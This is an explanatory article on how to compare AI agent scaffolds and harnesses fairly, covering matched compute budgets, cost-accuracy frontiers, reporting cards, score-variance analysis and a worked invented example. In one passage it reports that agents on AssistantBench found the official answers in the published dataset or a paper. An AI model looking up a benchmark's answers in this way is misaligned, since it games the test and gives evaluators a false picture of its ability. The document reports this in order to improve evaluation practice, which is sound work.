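### When score and spending rise together

Curves are most useful when a better scaffold also uses more compute. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, published in October 2026, Sergey Rodionov tested four versions of a Codex agent on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, visual puzzles whose rules the player has to discover. The baseline keeps playing. The stop-and-report version pauses when it is unsure, and a script prompts it to continue. The third version adds a script that restarts the level after a lost game. The fourth, built for ARC-AGI-3, also sorts its records by level and attempt and must keep a written account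 of how the game works. No version receives extra rules or solutions.

The table gives the average score, which rewards finishing levels in few actions, with the cost in brackets. Cost is in millions of tokens, weighted roughly by price:

| Model and reasoning effort | Baseline | Stop-and-report | With scripted restarts | Built for ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 27.6 (9.4) | 34.9 (14.2) | 45.9 (42.2) | 53.2 (64.1) |
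| GPT-5.5, extra high | 50.5 (16.1) | 52.4 (20.2) | 61.4 (45.5) | 71.1 (63.6) |
| GPT-5.6-sol, extra high | 70.8 (16.3) | 77.3 (16.6) | 84.6 (18.4) | 92.2 (27.0) |
| GPT-5.6-sol, maximum | 89.6 (15.3) | 91.0 (18.0) | 93.3 (18.9) | 97.9 (26.3) |

Score and cost both rise from left to right in every row. Rodionov doesn't claim that the spending caused the gains. The gains could instead have caused the spending, because an agent that reaches more levels plays longer. A second experiment shows that higher spending doesn't guarantee a higher score. Playing seven tutorial mazes before the real one raised the GPT-5.5 baseline's cost from 18.8 to 29.3 at extra-high effort, but its score on the real maze fell from 63.3 to 58.4.

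The rows also let us compare the scaffold with a simpler way to spend more, which is to raise the baseline's reasoning effort. At high effort, the specialised GPT-5.5 agent beats the baseline by 25.6 points. Raising the baseline's effort from high to extra high gains 22.9 points for about an eighth of the extra cost, so most of the scaffold's apparent value at high effort was available without the scaffold.

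The objection to matching budgets is stronger at extra-high effort. The specialised agent scores 20.7 points above the baseline for four times the cost, and the study includes no higher effort setting for GPT-5.5. The baseline had a limit on game actions but not on tokens, so it could have used more tokens but didn't. A scaffold that keeps a model working productively is useful, and a low token cap would have hidden that benefit.

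The study did not compare the agents at matched cost. Four baseline playthroughs of each game would cost almost exactly as much as one by the specialised agent, and a program could keep the best of the four. But the baseline would then get three extra playthroughs' worth of actions in each game, and the benchmark is meant to measure how quickly an agent learns a new game. Matching tokens would therefore give the agents unequal numbers of actions, the resource that matters most for this benchmark.

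### What a finished job costs

A buyer can often ignore token counts. In *Are Harnesses Worth the Cost?*, Jain (2026) had Codex build the same web service ten times with a harness and ten times without, at low reasoning effort. Both groups got a detailed brief, and the harnessed agents also got API specifications, worked examples and tools for testing their code as they went. A service was accepted only if it passed all 178 tests in a separate suite hidden from the agents.

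With GPT-6 Sol, OpenAI's stronger model in this experiment, all ten services passed with or without the harness. The harness used 10.5 times as many tokens, and it raised the average cost from \$0.41 to \$2.68 and the average time from about 7 minutes to 20. Because the baseline already passed all ten, neither the harness nor ten times the tokens could have improved the result.

GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model, passed in three of ten runs without the harness and in all ten with it. If the harness made no difference, a gap that large would arise about 0.3% of the time. Each Luna run with the harness cost \$0.273, a third less than the \$0.406 for a run of Sol without it. For this buyer, Sol without the harness is the relevant baseline for Luna with it, even though the two use different models and token budgets.

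The saving is uncertain, because ten successes in ten runs are consistent with a true success rate as low as 69%. If harnessed Luna fails one time in ten and plain Sol never does, the saving disappears once a failure costs more than \$1.33 to find and fix. At 13 cents saved per run, it would also take about 7,500 runs to recover \$1,000 spent on building the harness, unless the company already had the specifications and tests. Jain founded Specmatic, which makes tools for testing services against their API specifications, and so has a commercial interest in harnesses like this one, although the result with Sol goes against that interest.

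The experiment also can't show that the feedback loop itself is a good design. *Harnesses pay where models vary* (Foma, 2026), written by an AI agent that writes a blog, reports that Luna's rejected services passed 94.8% of the functional checks and that many failures involved details such as returning the wrong status code after a timeout. The harnessed agents had specifications with worked examples of such failure cases, so part of the gain may have come from that extra information. To test the loop itself, a researcher would have to give plain Luna the same documents.

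The comparison also lacks a baseline that reruns plain Luna until a service passes. At a 30% success rate, that would take 3.3 attempts on average, so it would be cheaper than the harness if a plain run cost less than 30% as much as a harnessed one. The buyer would need a good acceptance suite to know when to stop.

Careful budget matching is unnecessary when a scaffold raises the success rate while using less money and time than the baseline. *SCUBA* (Dai, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that operate Salesforce's business software through its screens. Giving the agents human demonstrations raised success rates to as much as 50% and cut time by 13% and cost by 16%. A buyer would still have to add the cost of having staff record the demonstrations.

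### When a weak scaffold is the bigger danger

A safety evaluation can underestimate a model's capabilities because users may later find better prompts and tools, or someone may steal the model and retrain it. METR (2024) therefore advises evaluators to use the best scaffold available, or to run several and keep the highest-performing one.

METR's guidelines divide the remaining failures by how easily someone could fix them:

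- Spurious failures have a simple fix that works on almost any task. For example, the scaffold may cut off the instructions, or the model may ask for confirmation from a user who isn't there. Evaluators should fix these even during the final test, or count the run as a success.
- Real failures have no obvious fix, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical idea. Evaluators should try to reduce them on development tasks but leave those that occur in the final test.
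- Trade-offs have a fix that helps on some tasks and hurts on others, such as checking every step so carefully that the tokens run out. Evaluators can treat them as spurious, or work on them with the development tasks and leave the rest.

Repairing failures during the final test is reasonable when the aim is to estimate what a model could do, because an easily fixed fault is weak evidence of how the model would perform once someone fixed it. Repairing only one side's failures would ruin a comparison of two scaffolds. Keeping the best of several scaffolds also favours lucky scores, but overestimating the model is the more cautious error. METR describes its recommendations as informed guesses and hadn't tested whether its three kinds of failure behave as expected.

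AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* asks for more of the usual scientific controls, including a suitable baseline, a pilot study and reports of negative results. It also uses elicitation to represent attackers with different levels of skill and compute. An estimate of an agent's maximum capability therefore still needs a compute budget, but that budget should reflect how much the attacker could use rather than how much a baseline used.

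Small budgets can distort these estimates. AISI estimated the length of cybersecurity tasks that models can complete with 80% success, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled human. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased that length from about 2 hours to 14 hours for the best models. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens, so the trend over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget. Comparing two generations of models at an equal budget of 2.5 million tokens would therefore have understated the progress between them.

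These ceilings often assume a reliable way to check answers. In one of McFadyen and colleagues' two conditions, agents could submit up to 999 answers per run and learned each time whether they were right. Such feedback is realistic for an attacker who can see whether a break-in worked, but not for a patient with a medical question. In other respects the estimates are conservative, because the researchers used one simple scaffold and didn't adapt it to each benchmark.

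### Do commercial harnesses reveal more?

If models performed much better in their vendors' coding harnesses than in evaluators' own scaffolds, published safety evaluations would underestimate what the models can do. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) examined this with two models. It compared their time horizons, the length of task that a model completes half the time, in the vendors' harnesses and in METR's usual scaffold. That scaffold is either ReAct, a simple loop of actions and results, or Triframe, in which copies of the model suggest several actions and rate them before each step.

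METR estimated the uncertainty by resampling its results. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, so neither scaffold was clearly better. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, which suggests that METR's Triframe may be better, but the difference isn't statistically significant.

METR gave both scaffolds the same token limit for a given model, which could have held back the one that needed more. Claude Code's results were still rising near its limit of 8 million tokens, so METR ran it again with 32 million, and the time horizon barely changed. When a budget is only a ceiling, testing whether a higher limit changes the result is more informative than checking that the limits were equal.

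METR acknowledges that its versions of the commercial harnesses were rough and that a GPT-5 model trained for Codex might have done better in it. The result also covers only two models from 2025. Claude Opus 5 solved almost twice as many Terminal-Bench tasks in one harness as in another, so evaluators can't assume that newer models are equally insensitive to the choice of harness. In October 2026, EconoTimes reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the benchmark operator's standard harness and 99.9% with a set-up called a Provider Adapter. An evaluator who ran only the standard harness would have underestimated what the model could score by 37 points.

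### Measuring a scaffold in training compute

A gain of ten points means different things on different benchmarks. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, convert such gains into a common unit. Take a model trained with compute $C$ and measure its score with the scaffold. Then estimate $C'$, the training compute that a model without the scaffold would need to reach the same score. The compute-equivalent gain is

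$$\text{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C}.$$

If a benchmark score rises by $b$ points for every tenfold increase in training compute, and a scaffold adds $g$ points, the scaffold's compute-equivalent gain is $10^{g/b}$. A seven-point gain is therefore worth about 5 times the training compute if $b$ is 10, but about 25 times if $b$ is 5. The estimate's accuracy depends heavily on how well researchers know the relationship between training compute and score.

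Davidson and colleagues estimated gains from published results, without running experiments of their own, and often could give only lower bounds. Toolformer, a small model trained to use a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on several benchmarks. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain was equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20 times. Most of the techniques they surveyed, which also include prompting and fine-tuning, improved performance as much as increasing training compute more than 5 times would. Because such improvements are cheap to develop, they suggest leaving a safety buffer by starting protective measures before a model reaches a dangerous level of capability.

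Compute-equivalent gain leaves out inference cost, which Davidson and colleagues list separately. LATS, a tree-search agent, had a gain of more than 10 on HumanEval but cost about 80 times as much to run as the baseline, a prompt with a few worked examples. Kapoor and colleagues later found that retrying GPT-4 at rising temperatures scored higher than LATS and cost much less.

Dividing one gain by another shows what the design contributes. If LATS is worth $C'_S/C$ and the best plain method on the same budget is worth $C'_B/C$, the ratio is $C'_S/C'_B$. In Kapoor and colleagues' results the plain method scored higher, so the ratio would be below 1. A researcher would conclude that the tree search added nothing on that benchmark. The original figure still warned safety evaluators, correctly, that a released model could perform like one trained with over ten times the compute. The two conclusions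 are compatible because they use different baselines:

| Question | Proper baseline | What to hold equal |
|---|---|---|
| Does the scaffold's design help? | The best plain use of the same model, with the same information, tools and verifier | Compute, at several budgets, with the baseline getting at least as much as the scaffold |
| What should I buy? | The cheapest alternative that does the job, including a different model | The job and the acceptance test; then compare cost per accepted result and waiting time |
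| What is the most this model can do? | The strongest scaffold already known for the model | The tasks and grading, with a budget as large as the relevant user or attacker could afford |

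## What should an honest comparison report?

Readers can judge a comparison only if the researchers report what the baseline was, what each side spent and how much the scores vary between runs. Four recent projects propose ways to report such details. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) focuses on cost, PACE on the baseline, and the Harness Card on the scaffold's settings. MedicalHarness separates the scaffold's effect from the model's and from chance.

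### HAL's frontier

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL; Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) uses one program to run many agents, log every model call and add up the cost. It reports 21,730 agent runs with nine models on nine benchmarks, at a total cost of about \$40,000. For each benchmark, it plots accuracy against cost and draws the accuracy-cost frontier, which is the best accuracy available at each cost.

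The frontier of accuracy against cost can be drawn as a convex hull, which joins the best agents with straight lines and leaves out any agent that falls below them. The lines are justified because a user can divide tasks between two agents at random. Suppose agent A solves 40% of the tasks for \$10 and agent B solves 60% for \$50. Sending a random half of the tasks to each solves 50% for \$30 on average. An agent that solves 48% for \$30 is therefore a worse choice than the mix, even though A alone is less accurate and B alone costs more.

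The frontier starts at zero cost and zero accuracy because a user can leave tasks undone. An agent that solves 15% of tasks for \$5 falls below the frontier, since running A on half the tasks would solve 20% for the same money. A buyer who has to attempt every task can ignore the option of skipping some.

Higher spending often did not improve scores. The most expensive run was on the frontier in only one of the nine benchmarks. The scaffold also had a large effect on cost. On Online Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, GPT-5 scored 42% for \$171 with the SeeAct scaffold, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored 40% for \$1,577 with Browser-Use. Those runs differed in model as well as scaffold. With Claude Sonnet 4 in both scaffolds, Browser-Use cost 6.4 times as much as SeeAct and scored about 3 points higher. With GPT-5 in both, it cost 4.3 times as much and scored about 10 points lower.

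Kapoor and colleagues also compared lower and higher reasoning effort in 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. In 21 of them, higher effort gave equal or lower accuracy. Their abstract says that higher effort reduced accuracy in most runs, which is too strong if any of the 21 were ties. If effort made no difference, we'd expect the higher setting to do better a little less than half the time, and it did better in 15 of the 36. More reasoning didn't reliably help these 2025 models, but the result is weak evidence that it hurt them. For the Claude models, "high" effort meant a budget of only 4,096 reasoning tokens.

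Most of HAL's results come from single runs, because repeating them would have cost too much. Its version of SWE-bench Verified has only 50 tasks, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points, and an agent can reach the frontier by luck. The frontier also includes only systems that somebody ran, so an agent on it might still lose to an untested baseline, such as a vote over plain answers.

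### PACE's procedure and card

Under PACE's procedure, researchers first fix the tasks, models and tools, and name the resource they will match. They then log all six resources for both systems and choose a baseline that used enough resources to support the intended claim. Finally, they estimate what plain sampling achieves on the scaffold's budget, calculate an interval for the difference by resampling the questions, and fill in an evaluation card.

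Sajjadi Mohammadabadi sorts baselines into four categories. Category A is a single greedy answer. Category B combines several samples without showing that the methods used equal amounts of any resource. Category C equalises a named resource or sets a common limit on it, and Category D plots a full curve of accuracy against resource use.

Measured accuracy goes up and down by chance, so the curve can fall as samples are added. Suppose votes over two, four, six and eight samples score 56%, 58%, 57% and 59%. PACE's main estimate replaces the 58 and the 57 with their average, so that the curve never falls. PACE uses a stricter curve to credit a scaffold with a gain, keeping the best score so far at each point (56, 58, 58, 59). To rule out a gain, it uses a curve estimated on separate halves of the questions, so that a chance peak in the baseline doesn't count against the scaffold.

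The card has seven fields, each with a question for reviewers:

| Field | Question | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Which category was it, and what did the researchers match? | Minimum |
| Resources | What is the status of each of the six? | Minimum |
| Tokens | Do the counts include instructions, repeated histories and routing calls? | Minimum, with more detail recommended |
| Direction | Did the baseline get at least as much (to claim a gain) or no more (to rule one out)? | Recommended |
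| Gap | How far is the scaffold from the sampling curve, and with what interval? | Minimum, with more detail recommended |
| Conditions | Did both sides have the same tools and verifiers, and are the seeds and logs available? | Recommended |
| Search | What did it cost to find the design, including the versions that failed? | Extended |

Only the most demanding level covers the search over designs, but that search matters a great deal when developers have tried many of them. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi simulated choosing among 20 designs with no real advantage, ignoring the search produced a false gain 24.6% of the time.

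Researchers can fill in the card honestly and still have a weak baseline. Readers will then at least know what they can't conclude.

### The Harness Card

Zhang and colleagues want every agent score to come with a description of the harness in seven layers. The right-hand column shows how they describe the most elaborate harness in their own experiment:

| Layer | What to disclose | Example |
|---|---|---|
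| Execution | Computing environment, network access, limits on steps and time | Docker, 50 steps, 120 seconds per step |
| Tools | Available tools, their descriptions, the format of error messages | Only relevant tools, short descriptions, structured errors |
| Context | Size limit, summarising, retrieval, memory | 32,000 tokens, summaries of old steps, retrieval of five earlier steps |
| Scheduling | Agent loop, stopping rule, retries, rollback | Three attempts, return to one of the last three checkpoints |
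| Observability | Logs and saved states | Full logs, ten checkpoints |
| Verification | Checks on outputs, tests, self-checks | Self-checking, full output validation, anomaly detection |
| Governance | Permissions and human approval | A list of permitted actions |

The card would have exposed some of the faults described earlier, such as the shell with no time limit. But its required fields don't include the limit on response length, which probably lowered OpenCode's score by several points in Liu and Han's tests. It also has no field for the cost or the baseline, so it complements PACE's card but can't replace it.

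Zhang and colleagues also recommend running at least two models in each of two harnesses, with everything else fixed.

### Splitting the variation in scores

*MedicalHarness* provides a way to analyse such a grid when each combination runs more than once. Let $y_{mh\sigma}$ be the average score of model $m$ in harness $h$ on run $\sigma$. Each run has its own seed, a number that sets a program's random choices. The score is the sum of five parts:

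$$y_{mh\sigma} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_h + \gamma_{mh} + \varepsilon_{mh\sigma}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_m$ is the model's effect and $\beta_h$ is the harness's effect. The interaction $\gamma_{mh}$ is how much better or worse the model and harness do together than the sum of those three terms, and $\varepsilon_{mh\sigma}$ is the difference between the run's score and the pair's average.

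Take two invented models, each run twice in two harnesses:

| | Harness X | Harness Y |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 48, 52 | 58, 62 |
| Model B | 68, 72 | 66, 70 |

The overall average is 62. Model A averages 55 and model B 69, so the model effects are −7 and +7. The harnesses average 60 and 64, so their effects are −2 and +2. Adding the effects of model A and harness X to the overall average gives 53, but that pair averages 50, so the interaction is −3. The other three interactions are also 3 points in size, and every run is 2 points from its pair's average. Squaring the four sizes (7, 2, 3 and 2) gives 49, 4, 9 and 4. The model therefore accounts for 74% of the variation, the harness for 6%, their interaction for 14% and the difference between runs for 6%.

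The real study ran five models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each. Averaged over four types of task, the model accounted for 58% of the variation, the harness for 12%, the interaction between them for 12% and differences between runs for 18%. About half of that interaction is probably noise, because each pair's average comes from only three runs. With this much variation between runs, the standard calculation gives an apparent interaction of about 6% even if no harness suited any model especially well.

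The best harness clearly led the runner-up in only two of 20 combinations of model and task type. In the other 18, the interval for its lead included zero. The harnesses also usually differed more in how often they produced an answer than in how good the answers were, so a comparison should report the share of attempts that ended without an answer.

### Where the standards conflict

Measuring usage in dollars can produce a different frontier from measuring it in tokens. In HAL's results, Claude Opus 4.1 was on the dollar frontier in one of eight benchmarks and on the token frontier in three. Dollars matter to buyers and reflect price differences between models, such as \$75 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 4.1 and \$10 for GPT-5. Token counts stay valid when prices change, as when the price of OpenAI's o3 fell by 80% after its release. Researchers can provide both measures by publishing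 separate counts of uncached input, cached input and output tokens with a dated price list, so that readers can recalculate the cost.

Evaluators also have to choose between running every model in the same harness and running each model in the harness where it performs best. Using the same harness gives every model the same conditions, but the choice of harness can determine which model wins. On Online Mind2Web, Claude Sonnet 4 beat GPT-5 by about 8 points in the Browser-Use harness, while GPT-5 won by about 5 points in the SeeAct harness.

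A locked harness can also become outdated. Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL) website reports that Claude Opus 4.5 did far better on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results, in a scaffold that uses Claude Code than in the one HAL had been using. After manual grading corrected some errors, it scored 95.5%, and the team declared the benchmark solved. But if every system uses its best scaffold, a win may reflect better engineering or more tuning. Zhang and colleagues accept either a locked harness or a grid that varies both models and harnesses. To support a claim about a scaffold, researchers should hold the model fixed and vary the scaffold, ideally repeating the comparison with several models.

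Public tasks let outsiders check the grading and repeat the experiment, but private tasks are harder to cheat on. On AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, HAL's logs showed eight cases in which agents found the official answers, either in the published dataset or in a paper. Releasing full logs makes this tradeoff worse because they reveal the tasks. Princeton University encrypts its logs and publishes a script to decrypt them. The encryption stops automated collection of training data but not a person who wants the answers. Researchers could use private tasks for the headline score and release a smaller public set with full logs so that others can check the method.

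### How many papers report this?

The available audits are small, and none took a random sample of papers. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) gave each paper zero, half or full marks on five fields: the benchmark's version, the harness, the model's settings, the cost and a breakdown of failures. The eight papers that introduced agent benchmarks averaged 0.38 out of 1, compared with 0.66 for the four papers on older benchmarks without agents, and none of the eight disclosed its inference cost.

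A single auditor did the scoring, and some rules were strict. For example, the original SWE-bench paper got zero for its harness, although it tested models with a plain prompt and had no scaffold to describe. The finding about cost depends much less on such judgements.

Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026), in *Rollout Cards*, examined 50 popular code repositories for training and testing agents and found that none reported the number of failed, errored or skipped runs alongside the headline score. They also documented 37 cases in which the choice of reporting rule can change the success rate, cost or timing calculated from the same runs. They propose publishing the complete record of each run with the scoring rules and a list of everything left out.

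Leaderboards do little better on cost. Kapoor and colleagues compared HAL with six other leaderboards and testing frameworks, and found that only one of the six fully compared costs and another did so partly. They had an interest in showing what HAL adds, but readers can easily check this sort of claim.

Matched budgets are also uncommon. Of the nine multi-agent studies in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's audit, six had a sampled baseline but no verified match on any resource, two matched a named resource, and one compared frontiers. Most of the nine set out to test multi-agent systems sceptically, so papers that introduce new scaffolds probably match budgets even less often.

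Full reporting is feasible. *AgenticVBench* (2026), a benchmark of video and audio production tasks, reports three runs of every combination, which cost about \$7,477 in total. It separates each run's tokens into five types, including cached input and reasoning output. It flags crashed runs that have no usage record and counts them as zero tokens, so the true cost may be somewhat higher.

### A short protocol

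These steps combine the strengths of the four standards and fill some of the gaps between them:

1. State the question. The right baseline for testing a design differs from the right one for choosing a product or estimating a model's maximum ability.
2. Fix the tasks, the scoring rule and the matched resource before the first scored run, and publish a dated copy. This stops developers from picking whichever benchmark or unit of cost makes the scaffold look best.
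3. Give both sides the same information, tools and verifier. Otherwise the gain may come from a calculator or a set of unit tests that the plain model could also have used.
4. Include a sampled baseline that spends at least as much as the scaffold, since a cheaper one can't support a claim of gain. Report smaller votes too. Researchers who have drawn eight answers can score votes over three or five of them without another call.
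5. Equalise the tuning, using tasks kept apart from the test, and say how many versions each side tried.
6. Rerun both sides, close together in time and through the same provider. Kapoor and colleagues found that one provider had replaced the DeepSeek R1 model behind an unchanged name, so a scaffold tested before the switch and a baseline tested after it would have used different models.
7. Report the difference with a paired interval, and the full cost of both sides. Include crashed runs and missing answers. If an agent hits a provider's usage limit and fails silently, the program may record a wrong answer.
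8. Release the logs and the result for every task. By searching its logs, the HAL team found that an official agent for TAU-bench, a customer service benchmark, had test examples in its prompt. The team had already spent about \$1,000 on runs with that agent, and the scores alone wouldn't have revealed the leak.

Following all eight steps can be expensive. A run of Online Mind2Web averaged \$452 on HAL, so at that price three runs each of a scaffold and an equally expensive baseline would cost about \$2,700. A team with less money should cut some reruns before cutting the sampled baseline. Fewer reruns may only widen the interval, but if the baseline is missing, nobody can tell what the extra spending would have achieved without the scaffold.

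### An invented claim

Suppose a company announces that its scaffold raises a model's accuracy from 50% to 62% on 200 questions with short answers. The scaffold costs \$0.40 per question, and a single answer without it costs \$0.05.

The company wants to claim that the design helps, so the baseline has to be the same model with at least \$0.40 to spend on each question. That buys eight plain answers and a vote. Both sides may use a calculator, and the company tunes both prompts on 50 other questions. Running the vote adds \$80 to the bill:

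| System | Cost per question | Correct out of 200 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | \$0.05 | 100 | 50% |
| Vote over eight answers | \$0.40 | 118 | 59% |
| Scaffold | \$0.40 | 124 | 62% |

Nine of the 12 points were available from voting, which leaves 3 for the scaffold's design. To find the interval, the company compares the two systems question by question. Their outcomes differ on 28 questions, or 14%. The scaffold alone is right on 17 of these and the vote alone on 11. The margin is

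$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.14}{200}} \approx 0.052,$$

so the remaining gain is 3 points, give or take 5. Ignoring the pairing would have given a margin of nearly 10 points.

The company can fairly say that the scaffold scored 12 points higher than a single answer and 3 points higher than a vote that cost the same, with an interval from −2 to 8 on the second difference. That interval includes zero, so the result doesn't show whether the scaffold's design helps. A chart like HAL's would put the scaffold on the frontier and leave the vote off it, even though the difference between them could be due to chance.

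More runs might settle the matter. If the 28 differences are mostly run-to-run noise, running each system four times and averaging the results would cut the margin to about 2.6 points, for \$480 more. If they reflect consistent strengths and weaknesses on particular questions, reruns will hardly narrow the margin, and the company will need about 1,200 questions for a good chance of detecting a true gain of 3 points.

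The result would look much weaker if the logs showed that the company had tried 20 versions of the scaffold on the 200 test questions and published the best. Suppose all 20 were equally good and any two also differed on 14% of the questions by chance. Luck alone would then raise the winner's score by about 3.5 points on average, which is more than the scaffold's lead over the vote.
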